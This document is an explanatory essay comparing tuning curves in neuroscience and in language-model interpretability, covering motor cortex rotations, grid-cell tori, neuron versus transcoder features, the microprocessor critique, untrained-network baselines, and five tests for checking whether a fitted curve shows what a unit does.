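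Rotating the activity of a real population of brain cells would usually change how much information it carries, because firing rates can't be negative and each cell has its own Poisson noise. The geometry also doesn't show whether a few selective cells carry a distinction or thousands of cells share it.

Researchers often plot only the two or three directions in which a population's activity varies most. Such a plot could show one population well and miss most of the variance in another that encodes the same angle. For evenly spaced Gaussian curves around a 360° circle, two directions contain 96% of the variance if σ is 60°, but only 32% if σ is 15°. With the 15° curves, it takes ten directions to reach 95%. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* describes this inverse relationship between curve width and the number of dimensions.

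### From cosines to rotations in the motor cortex

For their three-dimensional fits, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner averaged each cell's firing from when a target lit up to the end of the reach. That average hides changes over time. A motor cortex cell's firing often rises and falls several times during a reach, and its tuning while the monkey prepares to move is almost unrelated to its tuning during the movement.

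In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) looked for patterns in the activity of whole populations of neurons. They analysed nine sets of recordings from four monkeys, each covering 27 to 108 kinds of reach. A tuning model treats a neuron's firing rate as a function of movement variables such as velocity. They proposed instead that the population's current state largely determines its next state, and that any tuning of single neurons is incidental.

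To test this, they reduced each population's activity to six dimensions and fitted

dx/dt = Mx

where x is now the population's state and M is a matrix that allows only rotations. In two dimensions, M has zeros on its diagonal and −ω and ω off it, which makes the state circle at speed ω. In the plane with the strongest rotation, the state turned in the same direction for every kind of reach, including reaches in opposite directions. That plane contained 28% of the variance on average, and the two or three planes with rotations together contained 50 to 70%.

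Churchland and colleagues also simulated cells tuned to the recorded velocities, with matching numbers of cells and trials. Neither these simulated populations nor recordings from the muscles showed consistent rotations. But a sum of two rotations of fixed frequency could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The recorded population rotated at similar speeds in fast and slow reaches, which is hard to explain if the cells simply track the hand's movement.

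Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, replied with a much older method. They sorted the 218 neurons in Churchland's published data by when their average firing peaked. The neurons fired in roughly the same order in every kind of reach. A consistent order is enough to produce a rotation. If one neuron's firing follows a sine wave and another's lags it by a quarter of a cycle, plotting them against each other gives a circle.

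They then simulated 218 neurons that fired one after another, a millisecond apart, with random strengths and no tuning to movement. Churchland's method found circles in these data too when the sequence started earlier in some conditions than in others. When all the neurons fired together, it found none.

Lebedev and colleagues conclude that the rotations reveal little, if anything, about how the cells produce movement. Their simulation does show that rotations are weak evidence for a particular mechanism. However, the cosine model doesn't include a fixed order of firing, so the original curves leave out something important. Michaels and colleagues (2016) used a similar simulation but reached the opposite conclusion in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning*. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with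 a feedback controller* (2021) reports that rotations also appear in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position, when something pushes a monkey's arm. This suggests that feedback from the limb may help produce the rotations.

### A better variable for grid cells

The population view of grid cells has been less controversial because it improved the single-cell curves instead of replacing them. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 66 to 189 grid cells at once from each of six modules (groups of cells with the same spacing). They looked for the predicted torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in each module's combined activity.

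To find the torus, they counted holes in the shape formed by the cells' activity. Each moment of activity is a point in a space with one axis per cell, which they reduced to six dimensions. They drew a ball around each point, gradually enlarged the balls, and recorded which holes in the merged shape lasted longest. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features while the rats explored an open box, and the features lasted longer than in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

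The torus remained when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, although the track distorted the cells' hexagonal maps. In both environments, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing better than position in the room did for five of the six modules. Most cells fired at a single location on the torus. So a tuning curve still describes these cells well, but the best x is a variable that Gardner and colleagues could find only by recording many cells together.

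This variable also exists when the rat isn't moving. The torus appeared in five modules during dreaming sleep and in four during deep sleep, and each cell kept roughly the same place on it. You can't make an ordinary rate map for a sleeping rat. A rate map from a single track can't show the full pattern either, but *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) found the torus in mice that only ran on a wheel.

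The shape depends on more than the rate maps, though. *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) uses real data and a simple model to show that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making the torus appear. Single-cell work also has a strong record. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the discovery of cortical columns, in which neighbouring cells share preferences, to the search for each neuron's best stimulus.

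### Which axes matter in a transformer?

In a transformer, it is possible to work out from the equations which units could have curves worth fitting. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Suppose we rotate the whole stream by a matrix Q, so that h becomes Qh. We can multiply every weight matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and follow every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ. A neuron's input is then

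(w Qᵀ)(Q h) = w h

Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it gives coordinate 700 of the stream a completely different tuning curve. In models such as Llama, this requires first moving the scaling factors of the normalisation steps into the weights. A curve fitted to such a coordinate therefore mostly describes an arbitrary choice of axes. It makes more sense to describe the whole vector, as with the helix for numbers, or a direction that another part of the model reads.

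MLP neurons can't be rotated in the same way without changing what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have pre-activations of 1 and −1. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45° first, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis. The nonlinearity can lead training to align meaningful properties with single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee this.

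Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether the difference matters in practice. They asked how few units Llama-3.1-8B needs to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" after phrases like "The parents". They kept a chosen set of units, fixed all the others at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also tested removing only the chosen set.

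Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which belong to the residual stream. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, matching circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. This total counts a neuron separately at each token position. The sentences also followed a few templates, so more varied text might need more neurons.

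In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer as expected. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

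The result weakens the usual reason for studying learned features instead of neurons, which is that superposition spreads everything across too many neurons. A neuron in a small circuit still may not have a simple tuning curve, since it may do something else in other texts.

### How many learned features are neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to find out how much transcoders add to the neurons they are trained to imitate. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output weights both closely matched those of one neuron.

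In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the transcoder's features in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. They were active far more often than other features, so they accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In early layers, the share was often close to zero.

The 28 arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B also appeared as transcoder features. Removing the contributions of those features lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Tuning curves for these features would largely match the neurons' curves.

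Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run contained one with closely matching weights. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Share of recurring features that are neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
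|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

A tuning curve would therefore probably survive retraining only if it was fitted to a neuron feature. Making the transcoder 30 times larger only about doubled the number of recurring features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately.

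The low figures for other features may partly reflect their random starting values, so they don't prove that those features are meaningless. In a transcoder trained in a similar way, the input weights of such features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values after training. If a feature has similarity c to its starting value in each run and learns exactly the same thing both times, its similarity across the runs is only about 1 − c², because the two starting values are unrelated. A feature with c above 0.55 therefore fails the cut-off of 0.7 whatever it has learned. The training method also matters for neuron features, which accounted for only 13 to 25% of activations in these transcoders, much less than in the published ones for Gemma.

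Another test compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for its other features. This supports the idea that neuron features are the most faithful to the model's own computation, though 0.3 is not high.

### Strong and weak activations

Neurons compare less favourably with transcoder features when weaker activations are included. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily passages that activate one unit can be distinguished from passages that activate another. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on passages from the top of each unit's range, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' when the test used passages from the whole range.

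Tuning curves average strong and weak activations together, which is a problem if a neuron responds strongly only to numbers near 20 but weakly to dozens of unrelated things. A neuron feature leaves out many of the weak responses, since it is typically active only about a third as often as its neuron.

Setting weak responses to zero can narrow a tuning curve. Suppose a neuron's tuning curve is a Gaussian with σ = 10 and no baseline, and the matching learned feature subtracts half the peak height and sets negative values to zero. The half-width at half-height is 11.8 for the neuron but 7.6 for the feature, even though both detect the same thing. Researchers should therefore compare widths only between units with similar thresholds.

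Learned features are clearly better than neurons for specific, rare patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was really active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Learned features can also separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner signal for the colour.

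### One circle cut into many bumps

Learning features can also produce tuning curves that are not in the model. Training the method to use few features at a time, as mentioned for Haiku's crosscoder, can split a continuous curve into pieces. The number of pieces depends on the size of the dictionary, which is the list of directions that the method learns.

Suppose a model represents an angle x as the point (cos x, sin x) on a circle. A dictionary with four features, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every point exactly, provided that two features can be active at once. If only one can be active, the dictionary must use the feature nearest to the point. With m evenly spaced features, the average squared error is

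½ − sin(2π/m) / (4π/m)

as a fraction of the point's squared length. This is 18% for four features, 5% for eight and 1.3% for sixteen. Training therefore rewards a larger dictionary for cutting the circle into more pieces. A penalty on the total activation has a similar effect. With four features, the activations add up to 1.27 on average, but with many narrow ones the total can approach 1.

Each of the sixteen features would have a tuning curve with a single bump about 22° wide. They would look like cells with different preferred angles, but the circle has no preferred angles, and the size of the dictionary determines the width. Fitting a Gaussian to each bump would produce sixteen sets of precise parameters that describe how the dictionary divides the circle.

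Some families of bumps don't arise this way. The ranges of Haiku's character-count features hardly depended on the crosscoder's size, and most of the cleanest character-count features in Gemma 3 4B matched single neurons. To test a new family, a researcher can train dictionaries of several sizes from several random starts. If the bumps narrow as the dictionary grows, or their peaks move between runs, the curve to fit is the one that the whole residual stream traces as x changes.

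## Does a well-fitted curve show what a unit does?

Nobody fully understands how a brain or a large language model works, so researchers usually have no known answer against which to check what a tuning curve suggests about a unit's role. To avoid this problem, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and early game consoles. They simulated the chip and recorded all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

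### Transistors tuned to brightness

Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed, and a few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single peak, like an orientation cell, and others had more complex curves. The paper shows five of these transistors, and we know from the wiring that none of them has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If one stage has a dark screen and keeps one part of the chip busy, the transistors in that part will seem tuned to dark pixels.

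They also removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add binary digits, which only some of the games used, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stopped only that game.

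Jonas and Kording list several limits to the comparison between the chip and the brain. A small team designed the chip, whereas the brain evolved. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains seem to have far more redundancy. They accept that tuning curves may be better justified in the brain because its areas are more strongly modular, though they suspect that some of this modularity is an illusion.

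Unlike many neuroscientists, Jonas and Kording also did not control the stimulus, but used whatever brightness the games produced. Hubel and Wiesel chose the angle of each bar, and an experimenter who chooses the angles can show them in random order, which breaks any link between angle and the stage of the experiment. The chip result therefore counts most strongly against curves from uncontrolled recordings, such as a language model's activations on ordinary text.

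A language model shares features with both systems. Like the chip, it is deterministic and open to any intervention, but it learned its connections, and each of its neurons has thousands of inputs. Fitted curves have also helped to correctly explain at least one artificial network, a small one that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition.

### Grid cells in trained networks

Grid cells raise a related problem, because researchers have tried to infer the purpose of a tuning curve from the conditions under which it appears. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help with path integration, or keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider the evidence for this strong. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells,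 and the animals got worse at path integration. Researchers disagree about whether learning to path-integrate is enough to make a network develop grid cells.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, trained a recurrent network to track a simulated animal wandering around a square box. The network received the animal's velocity and output its position as the activity of simulated place cells. When the target place fields were broad, the network's hidden units developed square grids. When each target field had a ring of inhibition around it, the patterns became irregular. When the hidden units' activity also had to stay at or above zero, as firing rates do, many units developed regular hexagonal grids. Sorscher and colleagues concluded that such grids arise in networks trained to path-integrate "under simple biologically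 plausible constraints".

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, had already challenged earlier versions of this claim. They trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, and most learned to report position with an error below 10 cm. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8, and few networks met this lenient standard. Grids appeared only when networks were trained on a particular kind of target with an inhibitory surround, not when they had to report plain coordinates or place fields shaped like simple Gaussians.

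A short calculation shows why the surround matters. Suppose each target field is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, minus another Gaussian that is twice as wide and has the same total. The strength of a wave in this field depends on its frequency k (2π divided by the wavelength) as

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

This is zero at k = 0 and highest at k ≈ 0.96/σ. In the grid-cell equation, waves with frequency k produce fields 4π/(√3 k) apart, so the target favours a spacing of about 7.5σ, or 91 cm if σ is 12 cm. A simple Gaussian has only the first term, which is highest at k = 0, where the map is flat and has no grid.

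The choice of σ therefore also sets the grid spacing. In Schaeffer and colleagues' networks, wider targets produced grids with wider spacing. Nearly all the networks had grids of only one spacing, whereas an animal has several. When the researchers gave the target cells several fields of different widths, as real place cells have, the grids disappeared but the networks' position estimates were just as accurate.

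Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe and answer in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already explained the results. They also presented grids that persisted across a range of target widths, and new code that produced lattices from simple Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the range covered only 11 to 13 cm, and that between 8 and 20 cm grids appeared at some widths but not others, even in networks of the size used in the reply. The new code used a more elaborate network and produced square lattices. These vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reduced dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, although the network could still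 path-integrate.

Dorrell and Whittington don't consider sensitivity to parameters a fatal objection, since the brain could use the right ones. The shape of the targets is a bigger problem, because simple Gaussians describe real place cells better than fields with an inhibitory surround do. The theory also requires the correlation between the place-cell population's activity at two positions to depend only on the distance and direction between them. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) found that populations from 320 recording sessions deviated significantly from this pattern.

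Path integration does seem to explain part of the result. According to Dorrell and Whittington, models that only have to encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal grids, but the grids fall into two groups rotated by 30° relative to each other, whereas real grid cells with the same spacing share an orientation. Adding path integration to the models aligns the grids. A single unit's curve cannot show this alignment, which is visible only when comparing several units.

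Sorscher and colleagues point out that grid cells alone don't imply path integration, since a simpler network that only transforms place-cell activity also develops them. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) report grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

Removing units has not settled what the grid cells do in these networks. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the units with the highest grid scores, the network's estimate of position got much worse, while removing those with the lowest scores had little effect. But Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a network to operate in several environments and found that it depended on units with stripe-like maps and could path-integrate without its grid cells. Stripes get a grid score of about −1, so if Sorscher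 and colleagues' network had such units, they should have been among the low-scoring ones removed. Since removing those did little harm, the two networks may work differently.

Dorrell and Whittington describe a proposed explanation for the stripes, in which the network tracks movement along two separate directions with two sets of stripe-like units, then builds grid cells from them because the training target rewards grids. In the brain, however, the measured connections suggest that grid cells take part in the tracking itself. Two hexagonal rate maps could therefore look identical even if one cell did the calculation and the other only reflected the result.

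The networks' success at predicting real recordings has a similar weakness. Sorscher and colleagues used their networks' hidden units to predict the rate maps of 778 rat cells, and did almost as well as with cells from other rats. But they did equally well with random maps that had the same average and spatial correlations as the real ones.

### Tuned units in untrained networks

If an untrained network contains a tuned unit, learning the task can't explain that unit's tuning. Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for such units in networks built to recognise objects in photographs. They rendered views from 289 positions in a virtual laboratory, facing 24 directions at each, and ran the images through three kinds of network, both trained and with random weights.

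Many units met the study's criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, which respond near walls. Most were tuned to several of these properties. The study did not look for grid cells. A linear decoder could also predict the viewer's position, direction and distance from the nearest wall far better than chance, even from the untrained networks.

Luo and colleagues then removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and trained new decoders on the rest. These decoders did about as well as decoders trained after removing the same number of units at random. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder reduced performance more, but position could still be decoded from the remaining units. The researchers concluded that the tuned units had no special role.

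This experiment shows that information about position was spread widely, but because the decoder was retrained, it does not show which units a working navigation system would use. If a hundred units all carry information about position, a new decoder can learn to read it without any ten of them, but a network whose later layers already rely on those ten cannot adjust in the same way.

Reviewers for the journal eLife raised further objections. The walls of the virtual room had distinctive features, so units that detect edges could have seemed tuned to position. Real place and head-direction cells keep their tuning in the dark, but a network that only processes images can't. Few of the place-like units were independent of viewing direction, unlike many real place cells, and the criteria for classifying units were looser than those common in animal studies. One reviewer added that a null model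 undermines the evidence from brains only if real cells are no better tuned than the model's units, and that the study hadn't compared the two.

Luo and colleagues replied that they had never meant to model the brain. They wanted to give researchers a null hypothesis to test before claiming that a type of cell has a special purpose. The study is a good argument for such a test, but its title claims much more.

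The clearest warning for language models comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each learned feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the feature.

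The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, and the features in that control scored near chance. A feature can evidently have a good description even when the model's weights are random, provided that the same token always enters the model as the same vector.

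The features of trained and random models did differ in the variety of tokens they responded to. Most features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The description score didn't reflect this difference, because "activates on the word *river*" is an easy description to use.

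Tuning curves can have the same problem. A sharp peak at 7 may come from a feature that only detects the token "7", even in a random transformer. Random weights would be less likely to produce a smooth curve that also rises at 6 and 8, because nothing in an untrained model makes the vectors for neighbouring numbers similar.

### Are selective units more important?

A different line of research asked whether units with clear tuning matter more to a network than units without it. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied image classifiers, using an index of the same form as the orientation selectivity index:

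selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class of image that drives it most, such as cats, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The study ablated units and measured how far accuracy fell. Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the correlation between selectivity and the drop in accuracy was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

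In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) review later work in which removing many units together, instead of one at a time, suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all. In another study they review, removing units with strong orientation tuning did more harm than removing units with weak orientation tuning. The answer therefore depends partly on which kind of selectivity a researcher measures.

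Single-unit ablation is also an insensitive test. In the networks discussed in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), most units had little effect on accuracy when removed, and networks that generalised well were especially robust. A small effect is therefore normal in such networks, whether or not the unit is selective.

Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the training loss that penalised selectivity, so that the network had to learn the task with less selective units. They report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. Unlike ablation, this method can test whether a network could have learned the task without selective units, but it doesn't show what those units do in a network that has them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons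 in early training* (2023) found that class-selective units matter for learning in the first few passes through the data, which an ablation after training would miss.

All of these experiments used image classifiers. In language models, the results seem to depend on how researchers choose the units. Feucht and colleagues chose their 28 arithmetic neurons by output weights rather than curves, and removing them did great damage. Shabalin and Piotrowski started from tuning to the character count, and removing the neurons they chose barely affected line breaks. The tasks and models differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it doesn't support choosing important neurons by their curves alone.

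### Five tests for a fitted curve

Suppose a researcher has fitted a curve to a neuron and thinks the model uses the neuron to represent a number. Five tests can check this, and it makes sense to run the easiest first, since a failure there can make the others unnecessary.

**Prediction on new inputs.** The curve should predict activations in new sentence templates and at numbers left out of the fit. If it doesn't, it describes little beyond the original data. If it does, it describes the neuron's behaviour on that kind of text, but the neuron may still play no causal role in the model's output. The transistors' brightness curves might well have predicted their activity in another recording of the same game without showing what the transistors did.

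**Comparison with an untrained model.** The researcher repeats the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same prompts, number of units and selection rule. The random weights should be about as large as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that copies with weights matched in size resembled the trained model more closely than the model's own starting weights did, so these copies are a stricter baseline.

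Some smooth curves will appear even without training. In an untrained transformer, attention weights are typically almost equal, so at the nth token, each of the n tokens so far gets a weight of about 1/n. If every text begins with the same special token, that token's contribution shrinks smoothly as the text gets longer, and some units will seem tuned to position.

If the curves fit much better in the trained model than in the random copy, training produced the difference. The model may still not use this tuning, which could be a by-product of something else it learned. Equally good fits in the random copy don't rule out that the trained model uses the tuning, because training can build on tuning that was there from the start.

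**Ablation against matched random units.** Next, the researcher removes the tuned neurons and compares the damage with the effect of removing random sets from the same layer. The sets need to match in more than number. A neuron with an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 2 changes the residual stream ten times as much as one with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 1, so removing it will probably do more harm whatever its tuning. If b of m random sets do at least as much damage as the tuned set, then

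p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

If none of 99 random sets is as damaging, p is 0.01. The researcher should also measure the damage on text where the number doesn't matter, because the model may need these neurons for all text, just as every game needed the 1,560 transistors.

A large, specific effect shows that the model depends on these neurons for the task, but not that it uses them as the curve suggests. A small effect is harder to interpret. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 4 logits, with two neurons contributing 3 each and the rest of the model contributing −2. Removing either neuron alone reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both reduces it to −2 and makes the answer wrong. Measuring logits as well as accuracy would reveal each neuron's contribution, and removing the two together would reveal the redundancy.

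Backup components can mask the effect of an ablation even when it is measured at the logits. These parts of a model contribute little until another part fails, then take over some of its work. If removing a neuron lowers a logit by 3 but causes a later component to raise it by 2.5, the measured drop is only 0.5. To find the neuron's direct contribution, the researcher can hold the later components at the values they had before the ablation.

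An ablation can also cause damage by giving later layers an input they don't normally receive. Setting a neuron to zero does this if its activation is usually between 4 and 6. Replacing the activation with its average is often better, but if a neuron is at 0 on half the prompts and at 10 on the other half, its average of 5 never occurs. For a group of neurons that represents a number as a point on a circle, the average is the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any number.

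Copying the activations from a randomly chosen prompt avoids impossible values for the group, though the copied values may still not fit the rest of the sentence. If all three methods give similar results, the damage probably comes from losing the information.

**Replacement with fitted values.** To test the curve itself, the researcher patches in its predicted values and calculates

share recovered = (fitted − ablated) / (original − ablated)

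where each term is the model's accuracy under that condition. If the model gets 80% right normally, 20% with the neurons ablated and 65% with the fitted values, the curves recover 45/60, or 75%. This test should come after ablation, because if removing the neurons makes no difference, any curve will seem to work. The denominator would be close to zero, and the share would mean nothing.

The share is easier to interpret alongside the shares recovered by two other curves. One has a different functional form with the same number of parameters, a comparison Kantamneni and Tegmark did not include when they patched fitted neurons. The other is the fitted curve with its values assigned to the wrong numbers. If this shuffled curve recovers almost as much as the original, the shape of the curve explains little.

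A high share means that, on the tested prompts, the curve keeps what the model needs from these neurons and their responses to other variables can be discarded. Other equations could do equally well. For example, if later layers depend only on whether an activation is above 3, a crude step function will work as well as a carefully fitted Gaussian.

**A predicted change in the output.** In the most demanding test, the researcher gives the neurons the activations that belong to another number and says in advance how the output will change. For one neuron, the direct effect on an answer's logit is roughly

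[f(x′) − f(x)] × (w_out · u)

Here x is the number in the prompt, x′ is the substitute, w_out is the neuron's output vector, and u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit. The invented neuron from the first section has an average activation of 7 at 20 and 1 at 40. If w_out · u is 0.3 for the answer "20", replacing the neuron's value for 20 with its value for 40 should lower that logit by (7 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.8. The formula leaves out effects through later layers, so a measured change of a very different size would point to them.

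Changing one neuron will rarely change the answer, so the researcher usually has to change a whole group together, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they altered Haiku's count of characters. Correctly predicting the new answer is strong evidence, because almost any damage can make a model worse at arithmetic, but few kinds of damage would change its answer from 106 to exactly 62. When Wu and colleagues clamped single concept neurons, the text got worse but the concept didn't appear, so the intervention had an effect but failed this test.

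Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model normally relies on these neurons. A large enough change to their activations may affect the output through a route that contributes little on ordinary text. The researcher can reduce this risk by using only activation values that occur naturally, and by checking in the ablation results that the same neurons matter at their normal activations. The conclusion also applies only to the tasks tested, since a neuron that helps to add prices may have a different effect in a legal contract.
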